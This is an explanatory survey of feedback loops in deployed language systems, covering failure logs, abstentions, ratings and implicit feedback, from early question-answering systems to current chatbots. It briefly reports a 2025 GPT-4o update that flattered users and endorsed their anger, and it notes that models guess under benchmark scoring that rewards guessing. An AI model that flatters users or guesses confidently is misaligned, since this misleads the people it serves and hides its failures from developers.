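# Feedback loops in deployed language models: logging unanswered questions and how users adapt

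## How a deployed language system and its users change each other

A deployed language system is a chatbot, voice assistant or question-answering service that people use for their own purposes. Its developers usually keep a log of what users typed or said, what the system replied, and when. They search the log for requests the system handled badly and change the system accordingly. Users also adapt to the system by rewording requests, giving up on some kinds of request and trying harder ones. Each side's changes affect what the other encounters next, creating a feedback loop.

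In an invented example, a city library runs a chat assistant that answers from the library's help pages. Marta, who has borrowed an e-reader, types "can I take the e-reader to Portugal". The help page covers loan periods and chargers but not travel, and the assistant replies that the loan lasts three weeks. She tries "are e-readers allowed abroad", and the assistant replies that it has no information on that. She phones the desk, and a librarian says she can take it. The assistant's log records both questions and replies but not the phone call.

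On Friday a staff member goes through the week's failures, finds six more questions about travel, and adds two sentences to the help page. From Saturday the assistant answers these questions correctly. Marta never finds out, because she has already concluded that the assistant is good for opening hours and renewals. For the rest of the year she asks only about those, using three or four words each time.

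Written out as steps, the loop runs like this:

1. A user makes a request, worded to suit what the user thinks the system can do.
2. The system replies, and the log stores both.
3. A person or a program picks out the requests that failed.
4. A developer changes the system.
5. The user, who has seen the reply but usually not the repair, rewords the request, asks for something else or leaves.
6. The changed system meets the changed requests, and these enter the log in their turn.

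The order is a simplification, because the user reacts within seconds and the developer may take days or months.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, describes the faster half of the loop mathematically. The user's request at turn $t$ is the prompt $P_t$, and the system's reply is $R_t$. The distribution $Q^{model}(R_t \mid P_t)$ gives the probability of each reply to a given prompt, and $Q^{user}(P_{t+1} \mid R_t)$ gives the probability of each next prompt after the user sees the reply. When the two distributions are chained together, the mix of requests from the second turn onwards depends partly on the model.

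Li gives the example of an assistant that drafts emails. A user whose first draft is unusable stops using the assistant. One who gets a usable but bland draft asks for another routine email, and one who gets an excellent draft brings a harder task, such as explaining a worry about the team's direction. Under Li's assumed probabilities, if 100 users start with a routine request, the weaker model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones in the second round, while the better model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. Neither model changes between rounds. The simplified version assumes that users react only to the latest reply, whereas Marta's two bad replies affected her requests for a year.

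In a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The team noticed that some users got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. The team then let the assistant ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope, but the report gives no rate from before the change, so how much the clarifying questions contributed is unknown. The assistant has since been added to the government's phone app, where more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

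### What counts as an unanswered question

An unanswered question is a request that did not get the user what they needed, even if the system replied fluently and confidently. Unanswered questions take five forms, which need different fixes.

A language system may fail to answer a question because it misinterprets it. *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, a 2025 paper, lists failures of an internal assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA runs for its staff, including two that new documents would not have prevented. The assistant sent the question "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the component that handles public holidays instead of the one that handles company policies. It failed on another question because it expanded the acronym RESS incorrectly.

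The system may have replied that it does not know or cannot answer, which researchers call an abstention. Some abstentions expose a gap, like the missing sentences on the library's page. Others are deliberate. For example, GOV.UK Chat declines questions outside government guidance, and a developer who changed it to answer them would be undoing that decision.

A wrong answer is different, because the user may believe it and leave satisfied. An answer can also be true but useless, like the one Marta got when she asked about Portugal and was told the loan period. Many answers fall somewhere between the two. The Government Digital Service explains that when assessors mark a GOV.UK Chat answer as inaccurate, the assistant has often addressed some parts of the question and missed others.

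Finally, the user may abandon the attempt. A single request can pass through several of these forms, as Marta's did: useless, declined, abandoned.

Abstentions are the easiest failures to count, but they make up a small share of failures in general-purpose chatbots. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sampled replies from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, while the LMSYS conversations came from a website where people compare models. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. They were no more common among the replies that users complained about, and most complaints concerned answers users had received. Abstentions can be more common in a system confined to one body of documents. GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate leaves roughly one in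 eight questions within its scope unanswered.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building chat assistants, labels each question "answered" or "unanswered". A separate AI check grades a sample of the answers as good or poor, so a question that gets a wrong answer still counts as answered. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* defines a session as abandoned if the user engaged with the assistant and 30 minutes then passed without a resolution or a transfer to a person. But in the product's generative mode, a session that times out with no step waiting for the user's input counts as resolved, even if the user read a wrong answer and closed the window.

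### Explicit and implicit feedback

Developers learn of failures partly from user feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as the thumbs-down Marta could have clicked under the reply about loan periods. Implicit feedback is a judgement that somebody infers from what the user does for another reason, as when Marta reworded her question to get an answer.

Liu and colleagues use four categories of negative implicit feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out that the reply was wrong, points out the error and corrects it, or asks for something the reply left out. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classes both ratings and corrections as explicit feedback and reserves "implicit" for passive traces such as clicks, skips and time spent.

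How much feedback users seem to give depends on what researchers count. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4% contained any feedback, much of it no more detailed than "wrong". Yet when Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, they found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. The large analysis counted whole conversations and relied on automatic detection, while the small one counted individual messages and included every request for a missing detail. It seems that users who stay to argue with a chatbot give a lot of feedback, but most do not stay. Users may hold back because people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social downsides, a finding from organisational psychology that Sharma and colleagues cite.

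Even a clear signal such as a thumbs-down can be hard to use. NVIDIA's assistant had about 800 active users a week, and its developers collected 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were thumbs-down. They traced 26 of those to questions sent to the wrong component and estimated that another 16 or so came from faulty rewriting of the question. They put the remaining 453, more than nine in ten, in a category named "other".

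A user may also complain when the system has done nothing wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The preference is worth remembering for this user, but training on it would teach the system to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers therefore used a second model to screen out feedback that should not apply to all future users with the same question.

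### What a developer can change, and how fast

After release, the main things a developer can change are the documents the system searches, its standing instructions, and its trained weights.

In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software splits each page of guidance into coherent sections, finds those closest in meaning to the question, even if the wording differs, and ranks the more current and relevant ones higher. If a fact is missing or outdated, editing a page can fix the problem. Microsoft synchronises connected files in Copilot Studio every four to six hours, so a correction made in the morning can reach users the same day.

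The library could edit its page to answer one question, but the GOV.UK team's assistant covers all of the government's published guidance, so the team accepts only changes that work across that whole range.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, such as an order to answer only from official guidance. Developers can change it quickly, and a change affects every conversation at once. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited the text between steps to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Users' complaints about quality, which also had two other causes, led Anthropic to run a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company removed the line on 20 April, according to its *An update on recent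 Claude Code quality reports*.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as answers written by people. Preference training compares two replies to the same request and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Users' reactions can supply these comparisons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that uses a user's follow-up message to guide a rewrite of the reply that disappointed them, then pairs the rewrite with the original. Changing the weights would be a very indirect way to fix a missing library rule, but it makes more sense for faults of skill or manner that recur across many topics.

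Releasing new weights has usually taken weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models built to be engaging, lists 15 versions released from one March to the next, roughly two to six weeks apart. Changing a model's instructions can be faster than changing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous weights, which required no new training, began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

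Developers can now update weights much faster than that. The makers of the coding tool Cursor collect users' reactions to its Composer model, adjust the weights, test the result and release it, all in about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can ship several improved versions in a day. Users may therefore be adapting to a model that is replaced the same day.

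### Two questions for the evidence

A rising accuracy score does not prove that logging failures improves a system. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, but the Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists' work and advances in the underlying models, and those advances would have happened without any log. A fair test asks the system the same questions before and after a repair and keeps everything else the same. It must also check whether the repair did harm. OpenAI's flattering update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes this signal probably made the flattery worse.

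The other question is whether practice makes users better at asking or they only settle into habits. As early as 1984, researchers were comparing how users adapt with how systems adapt. In the strict sense, users have learned if the same person gets more out of the system after six months than in the first week. Comparing frequent users with occasional ones cannot show this, because the two groups may already differ early on, as Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found for Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

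Habit can keep users on a default setting even when changing it would fix a problem. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, and users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the new default. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change for them.

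## Early question-answering systems that logged their failures

In the 1970s and early 1980s, programmers wrote question-answering systems' vocabulary and grammar by hand. When a question failed, they could usually trace the failure to a missing word or a faulty rule, correct it and run the question again. A few teams also kept detailed records of what people typed and published the counts, so readers can follow the whole feedback loop in systems with fewer than a hundred users.

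### LUNAR

LUNAR answered questions about the chemistry of rocks from the Apollo 11 mission. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) explains that a geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminium as AL2O3 and the rocks as TYPEAS. Woods wrote elsewhere that the aim was to adapt the machine to ordinary English instead of requiring people to adapt to the machine.

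In 1971 the team demonstrated a preliminary version of LUNAR to lunar geologists at a conference. The system processed 111 of their requests and answered 78% correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the system's dictionary, which the team easily corrected during or just after the demonstration. The last 10% failed because LUNAR could not parse or interpret the sentence. Those failures are harder to repair, since a change to the grammar can affect every sentence with the same construction.

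Harry Tennant, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, called this record impressive but questioned how much it proved. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, points out that somebody screened the requests before an assistant typed them, removing comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that the database could not answer. The discarded questions would have shown what geologists expected from such a system, since many had asked them before anyone could tell them what the database contained. The 78% therefore measures how well LUNAR coped with English, but gives little indication of whether it held the information people wanted.

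Using a typist also hid smaller problems. One request appears in the records as "K / RB RATIOS", and Tennant asks whether LUNAR would have accepted "K/RB" without the spaces, or the words "potassium rubidium". Woods maintains that the assistant typed each request exactly as the geologist asked it, but acknowledges that LUNAR was never fully subjected to real operational use.

### Repairs during use at White Plains

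In 1978 and 1979, the planning department of White Plains, New York, used IBM's Transformational Question Answering system (TQA) to search the records of about 10,000 parcels of land. Before TQA, planners with an unusual question had to ask the city's computing staff to write a program, which took so long that they seldom asked. During the gasoline shortage of 1974, staff had searched the file by hand for every gas station so that police could direct traffic there.

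Damerau (1981), in *Operating Statistics for the Transformational Question Answering System*, shows how TQA handled the question "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?":

1. It looked up each word and joined "gas station" and "traffic zone" into single units.
2. It built two possible sentence structures, because "in traffic zone 579" could belong to the gas stations or to the sentence as a whole, and kept the one that its grammar could interpret.
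3. It translated that structure into a search for parcels in zone 579 with the land-use code for gas stations.
4. It ran the search and listed the addresses.

TQA kept two logs. One stored everything that appeared on the user's screen, and the other stored the result of each processing step so developers could find where a question had failed. When a user typed an unknown word, TQA displayed it and let the user change it. When a word had two meanings, such as "area" (of a parcel or of a floor), TQA asked the user to choose, much as GOV.UK Chat now asks clarifying questions. Each of these events occurred 119 times in 1978.

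Petrick (1981), in *Field Testing the Transformational Question Answering (TQA) System*, reports that TQA completed 513 of the 788 queries users typed that year, or 65.1%. Another 147, or 18.7%, were parsing failures, in which TQA could not analyse the sentence well enough to start a search. Most of the rest ended in crashes, program errors or cancellations by the user. "Completed" means only that TQA searched the database and returned a response. In 61 cases the response was that the database held nothing relevant. Damerau believes that most of these replies were right, but some came from faults in the system. Excluding all 61 would lower the completion rate to 57%.

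When the developers found a failed query, they usually tried to change the system until that query worked. They kept adding to the dictionary, the grammar and the rules for turning sentences into searches, though more slowly over time. When they reran the queries at the end of the field test, half of those that had failed now worked. Damerau reran the 1978 failures on the version of 14 May 1979, and a little over 60% worked. Spelling had been corrected and ambiguous words resolved for that rerun, which may explain part of the difference. Many of the remaining sentences could not be made to work, including some, such as "Who killed Cock Robin?", that a land database cannot answer.

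The rerun was not quite a fair test of the repairs, because the developers had written many of them for these same sentences. It shows that the developers could fix failures they had seen, but not whether the system could answer the next planner's question. Neither Petrick nor Damerau reports whether any queries that had worked before failed after the repairs.

In live use, TQA completed 40% of queries in January, 85% in April, 58% in June and 78% in July, and Damerau found no trend over the year. The system was getting better, but student interns had arrived for the summer and were exploring it, sometimes just playing with it, so they typed words and constructions that it could not handle.

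Use of TQA also fell, from 180 queries in March to 8 in December. A new director had moved much of the planning work to outside consultants, and construction was disrupting the office. Someone who saw only the log might instead conclude that the planners had given up on a disappointing system.

The planners also adapted by rewording failed queries, and Petrick found few cases where this had not worked within three attempts. This probably overstates how well they could manage alone, because they sometimes phoned the developers to ask for a wording that would work. TQA's log, like the one in Marta's library, did not include the phone calls. One member of the department, who switched the system on and off each day, accounted for more than half of its use, so the results reflect one practised person more than a typical planner.

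The planners also learned that TQA could not handle many sentences with personal pronouns or the word "each", and according to Damerau they avoided such sentences. The developers' list of failures therefore understated how much ordinary English TQA could not handle.

Users tended to copy wording from the screen, even when their own wording had already worked, and this caused new failures. TQA displayed "gas station" as GAS_STATION, its internal label, and some users then typed "Gas Station" with capital letters. TQA interpreted this as a landowner's name, searched for property belonging to Gas Station and found none. The developers noticed the pattern and changed the display so that TQA repeated either the user's own words or a variant it would accept.

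TQA also collected explicit feedback by prompting for a comment after every answer. The planners were mostly satisfied and found the prompt a nuisance, so the developers made it optional. When the developers met the users in person, they learned that the users cared less about better grammar than about having more of their files in the system, such as the records of zoning appeals. The developers could not have learned this from the failed sentences.

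### A mail program built from novices' commands

At White Plains, users and the system both adapted, but nobody decided how much each should change. Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984), at Digital Equipment Corporation, treated this as the designer's choice. When people have difficulty with a system, the designer can either give them training and documentation or change the system to suit them. Earlier researchers, whom the paper quotes, had compared people's text editing with an ideal model and concluded that the people needed training. Good and colleagues instead assumed that novices behave sensibly. They built an electronic mail program with no help, menus or instructions, then tried to make it accept whatever novices typed.

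The 67 participants had never used electronic mail. Each received a sheet of eight tasks, worded to avoid suggesting commands. One task, for instance, was to "get rid of" any memo about morale. Participants typed whatever seemed natural, and the software carried out any command it recognised. If it did not recognise a command, a hidden operator judged whether the command was simple enough for software to handle. If so, the operator typed an equivalent that the program accepted, and the participant saw the result as though the program had recognised the original command. Otherwise the operator sent an error message. The researchers regularly studied the logs and revised the software to recognise more of what people had typed.

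The operator kept the conversation going and reduced error messages, which push people to change their wording. One participant using the earliest version tried to remove the morale memo with "destroy", "erase", "throw away" and "clear", and got an error each time. The fourth command logged is no longer what that person would most naturally type.

Good and colleagues did not simply add a rule for each failed command. They looked for the general pattern behind several failures, a job that developers now partly give to software that groups similar requests. When people typed "#3" or "memo 3" where the program expected "3", the researchers wrote rules that covered many ways of naming a message. The final version contained 30 changes, and Good and colleagues worked out how many of the participants' commands depended on each. Some examples:

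| Change to the software | Share of commands that needed it |
|---|---|
| Accept the three most common synonyms for each item | 33% |
| Let users identify a message by any part of its heading, such as sender or subject | 26% |
| Accept forms such as "memo 3" and "#3" | 20% |
| Accept the fourth and fifth most common synonyms | 5% |
| Correct spelling | 3% |
| Accept all the other synonyms | 1% |
| Accept "Mr.", "Mrs." and "Ms." before names | under 0.5% |

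The shares overlap because many commands needed more than one change. "Discard memo 5", for example, needed both the synonym "discard" and the rule for "memo 5".

Most people chose from the same few words, so recognizing three synonyms helped a lot. Of 143 commands to delete something, 96 used "delete", 14 "discard" and 8 "erase", or 83% in total. The keyboard had a key labelled DELETE, which probably made that word more popular. The researchers had taken their original command names from existing mail systems, and these names matched only 26% of the commands that contained verbs. Nobody typed the original name of the most frequently used command.

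Good and colleagues give two pairs of figures for the improvement, 7% to 76% and 3% to 80%. For the first pair, they collected 1,070 spontaneous commands from all 67 participants, excluding repeated attempts, phrases copied from the task sheet and replies to the program's prompts. The first version could handle 78 of these commands (7%), and the final version could handle 816 (76%). Like TQA's rerun, this comparison used the same commands for both versions, and it has the same weakness, because the researchers had derived the final version's rules from many of those commands.

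The second pair gives the mean hit rate, which is the share of a participant's commands that the software interpreted correctly without the operator. It was 3% among people who used the first version and 80% among those who used the last. Since these were different people, the 80% is better evidence that repairs based on some users' failures help others. The comparison is imperfect because repeated attempts count towards the hit rate, which lowers the score of a version that keeps failing. The researchers also changed the keyboard during the study and, midway through, began having each participant type the word "time" as a demonstration, so later participants had slightly more help.

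The software did not detect some of the remaining failures. A few participants typed "To Dennis Wixon" because they wanted to write to him, but the program listed the messages he had already received.

Participants also copied what they saw, as TQA's users had. After viewing a list of messages, they often opened one by typing all or part of its line. Good and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported this mimicry before, although Damerau had described it three years earlier. Good and colleagues recommended that designers write a system's messages in the style it accepts from users. This adapts users to the system without training them, so the two approaches differ less than they first appear to.

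### Habitability

A system that accepts only part of English can still be comfortable to use if people seldom stray outside that part. Hone and Baber (2001) trace this idea to Watt, who in 1968 called a computer language habitable if its users can express themselves without straying into sentences it does not allow.

Users may find it hard to tell which questions a system will accept. *A Ladder User's Guide (Revised)* describes LADDER, a system that answered questions about naval command and control. LADDER could search databases on several computers and recover from some errors. It accepted a question about the distance between the ship PECOS and Honolulu, but rejected the same question when the user left out the word "the" or named Honolulu first.

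Tennant proposed testing a system's habitability by recruiting people who know the subject but have not been taught to use the system, and giving them problems that it can solve. The problems are blank tables and graphs, so that their wording does not suggest how to phrase a question. The result then depends on whether people's ordinary English fits what the system accepts.

In 1978 Miller, Hershman and Kelly evaluated LADDER, and Tennant thought their method came fairly close to this, apart from the training. Participants received a description of the database several days in advance and then had a 90-minute lesson. They heard a long explanation of LADDER's syntax, copied out five queries and composed 39 of their own. An expert corrected these and gave five acceptable wordings for each, so every participant had seen about 200 examples before the test began. The evaluators discarded the data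 from two of the 13 participants because those two had made little or no progress.

LADDER's evaluators gave users moderate training before testing them, arguing that this was realistic and that untrained users would make the system look severely limited. Tennant objected that this tested people's ability to learn LADDER's version of English, when the point of such a system is to spare them the effort. Tennant accepted the evaluators' reasoning, but held that results would be comparable between experiments only if users received no training in what the system accepts. A navy could reasonably give its officers 90 minutes of instruction, but the results would then apply to trained officers, and a city library or government website could not expect its visitors to do as well.

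Users can also help adapt the system. *Human Engineering For Applied Natural Language Processing* (Hendrix, 1977) describes LIFER, a toolkit for building language interfaces, which let casual users add their own synonyms and paraphrases.

Tennant tried the habitability test on PLANES, an Illinois system that answered questions about naval aircraft and their maintenance. Fourteen aviation students typed 429 requests, 27 of which ran into unrelated software bugs. PLANES processed 68.4% of the other 402 properly and 29.1% improperly, and could not interpret 2.5%. A log of only the requests PLANES could not interpret would have missed most of its failures.

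The success rate was also a poor guide to whether the students got what they needed. To find how many hours a plane had been out of service in each month of 1973, one student typed the question twelve times, changing only the month, which counted as twelve successes. Another student asked for all twelve months at once, which counted as one. Many of the students with the highest success rates solved relatively few of the problems.

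PLANES would have accepted "Feb" as a follow-up to the question about January, but none of the students who repeated themselves tried it, so they had adapted to a limit that did not exist. Tennant therefore added a second test, in which participants knew that a person at another terminal was answering their questions. Malhotra had earlier found that people held back when they believed they were talking to a computer, even a remarkably capable one. Tennant hoped to compare what people asked another person with what PLANES could handle, and so find gaps that would not appear in a log of its own users.

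### How far these results extend

The repairs were manageable because the systems covered narrow subjects. TQA's queries concerned one set of land records, and everyone who used the mail program had the same eight tasks. Good and colleagues warned that a different set of tasks might have produced a different interface. They thought the full method, with its hidden operator, suited fairly small subjects that people already understood from life without computers, such as letters and chequebooks.

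Logging failures is less useful if every new user runs into new kinds. Tennant counted the new kinds of error each successive student introduced, hoping for a rapid decline, but the numbers were too scattered to show one. The mail study suggests that rare failures may not matter much, since the most useful change affected a third of the commands and the least useful ones under half a percent each. That is encouraging for a service where many people want the same few things, but it is much weaker evidence about a general chatbot, whose users may want almost anything.

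Tests on experienced users can miss failures that newcomers would encounter. Two early studies of USL, another system for querying databases in ordinary language, relied on people who knew it well, and one study analysed 2,200 requests from a single user. Tennant argued that such people had already adapted to the system, so their remaining errors did not reliably show what it lacked.

Laboratory results can be too optimistic as well. Researchers at New York University compared USL, a natural-language system, with SQL, a formal language for database queries. *Natural Language for Database Queries* reports that their larger laboratory experiment showed some promise for natural language under certain conditions. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* covers 87 real work tasks and 1,081 queries. SQL did better on a variety of measures, though natural language took less effort,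 and people performed much worse than the researchers had expected from the laboratory studies. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of real work and to generous grading in the laboratory. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) observe that evaluations of such systems still often overlook usability and users' trust.

None of these studies can show whether individuals became better at asking questions over several months. The mail sessions lasted about an hour. TQA was in use for two years, but other staff used it under the main user's sign-on code, so the log usually does not identify who typed a question.

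## How a system detects that it has not answered

When TQA could not analyse a sentence, it stopped, and its log showed at which step. Chatbots built around intents (fixed types of request, such as "renew a loan") also give developers a fairly clear record of failure.

### Confidence thresholds

An intent-based chatbot compares each message with sample phrasings for each intent and gives every intent a confidence score. If the highest score reaches a threshold set by the developer, the chatbot sends the reply for that intent. Otherwise it replies that it did not understand and adds the question to a list of unrecognised questions. Tilde's *Training view "Unrecognized questions"*, a help page for a commercial chatbot product, describes such a list. Each entry shows the time, the user's exact words, the chatbot's response and a tick if a trainer has already dealt with the question, for example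 by adding it to an intent.

Suppose Marta's library had a chatbot of this kind, and the best match for "can I take the e-reader to Portugal" was the intent "loan periods", with a score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, the question would go onto the list, where a trainer could see that the chatbot needs an intent for travel. If the threshold were 0.5, the chatbot would tell Marta the loan period and add nothing to the list. Lowering the threshold produces more answers, but the wrong ones no longer reach the trainer. If it were raised to 0.9, the chatbot would also reject "how late r u open sat", which scored 0.85 for opening hours, and the user would not get the correct answer.

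To choose a threshold, a developer can label a few hundred logged questions by hand and count how many wrong replies the system would send, and how many right ones it would withhold, at each setting. No practical threshold stops a wrong reply that has a high confidence score. If the word "e-reader" had raised the loan-periods score for Marta's question to 0.93, even the strictest of these thresholds would have let the wrong reply through. A developer can also shorten the list of unanswered questions by lowering the threshold, without improving any answers.

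### Language models that guess

A language model chooses each word or part of a word in its reply according to probabilities, rather than matching the question to a list of intents. Developers can sometimes record these probabilities, which are an unreliable substitute for an intent score. A true answer can have low probabilities because there are several good ways to phrase it, while a false date can have a high probability because it fits the sentence. A system that searches documents can refuse to answer when no passage is close enough to the question. But the library's e-reader page was close to Marta's question and still did not cover travel.

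A model can also abstain, and a developer can search the log for abstentions. The more often the model guesses instead, the fewer unanswered questions this search finds. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess, using short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the model gets no documents or search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

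Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines the hallucination rate as:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of a model's misses that were wrong answers. The rest are abstentions and partial answers, so a log of abstentions could catch at most that remainder. The figures for the GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026).

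| Model | Misses on which it guessed | Most that an abstention log could catch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

The model with the most complete log of failures does not necessarily answer the most questions correctly. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly. Opus's published scores imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Opus would therefore help more users, but its developers would have no abstentions to alert them to those wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that abstained every time would have a complete log of failures and help nobody, but its score of zero would have placed it fourth out of 36 on the first version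 of the test.

Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this scoring encourages overconfidence during training.

The 41% and 96% show how much models can differ under the same conditions, but the developer of a particular service would have to measure its own rate because test questions differ from live traffic. Artificial Analysis selects questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, and removes those that are too easy for leading models. Users ask many easier questions, often of systems that can look things up. They also ask for things such as a draft email, where a reply can be unsatisfactory even if no fact is missing. The instruction to abstain when unsure may also make models more cautious than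 they are in an ordinary chat service.

### Ratings

A user can click thumbs-down on a reply without writing another message, but few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings appeared in only 2% of conversations.

Users may not rate a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who gave a reason for not submitting ratings, 35% did not know they could, 27% lacked the time or interest, and 9% were unsure how.

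Many bad replies go unrated. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports on a public chatbot whose users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its replies. Crowdworkers checked 6,207 replies that had no rating and judged 82.5% of them good. If the other 17.5% were bad, unrated bad replies outnumbered the thumbs-downs by more than seven to one.

A developer cannot estimate the failure rate from the share of ratings that are positive either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, but warns that raters are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones.

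### Rewording, correction and complaint

Follow-up messages cover far more conversations than ratings do. At Cider Chat, about 67% of conversations contained more than one user message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied users' unprompted reactions in such messages. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in the LMSYS collection and removed those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 conversations. They sorted the feedback into the four negative categories that Liu and colleagues later adopted, plus a fifth for praise. They counted 37 repeated or reworded requests, 24 requests for something the reply had left out, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction, and 9 messages of approval or thanks.

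Rewording shows that the user still wants an answer, and it gives the developer a second version of the question. It is hard to detect from one message. Marta's "are e-readers allowed abroad" looks like a new question unless somebody compares it with the one about Portugal, and the two have few words in common. A user may also reword a request after a good reply because they have thought of something better to ask for. Looking for rewording also misses everyone who gives up after the first attempt.

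A correction is more useful because it identifies the fault. But the user has to know enough to spot the error, and people often ask because they do not know the answer. Marta could tell that the loan period was irrelevant, but if the assistant had wrongly told her that e-readers must stay in the country, she would probably have believed it.

A complaint such as "that's wrong" shows which reply failed but not what was wrong with it. People may also let errors pass without complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with a 2019 collection in which earlier researchers had marked the chatbot's errors. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors and only 11 pieces of feedback.

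A user's thanks do not reliably indicate success. Liu and colleagues found that many of the messages that had drawn praise in LMSYS were attempts to get harmful material out of the model, with the user praising it so that it would continue.

### Finding these reactions automatically

No developer can read a million conversations, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model their five categories and had it copy out any feedback it found. They tested it on the conversations they had already labelled. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the 101 real cases, which is its recall. When the model also had to choose the right category, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%.

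Some of the mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked, received a general explanation, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model treated this as a request for something missing from the reply, whereas the researchers considered it a new question. A second person labelled part of the sample and agreed with the first well but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

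The researchers ran the method on the whole LMSYS collection and extracted 173,859 examples from 115,312 conversations. If the method was as precise there as in the test, only about 75,000 of those examples were feedback by the researchers' definition.

Detectors can score better on selected excerpts than on whole conversations. Liu and colleagues wrote new instructions for a model, which then found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts that each ended with feedback. When the model checked every message in complete conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

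Another approach is to learn the signs of dissatisfaction from conversations that users have rated. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to derive written criteria from chats with thumbs ratings, then applied them to 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. About 12.8% contained a signal of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, with 13,582 conversations classed as dissatisfied and 5,447 as satisfied. Few users rate anything, so criteria learned this way may work less well for those who don't.

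All of these methods look for reactions that an outside reader could recognise. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The set was small, with 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 17.8% followed a marked reply. Each detector ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow a marked reply. The researchers scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when the true cases come near the top. A random ranking would score 17.8%, while the best methods scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%.

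Giving GPT-5.1 the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message lowered its score to about 20%. In one case, the reply explained how to build a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code that did not seem to follow from it. GPT-5.1 classified this change of subject as dissatisfaction, but the user was not dissatisfied.

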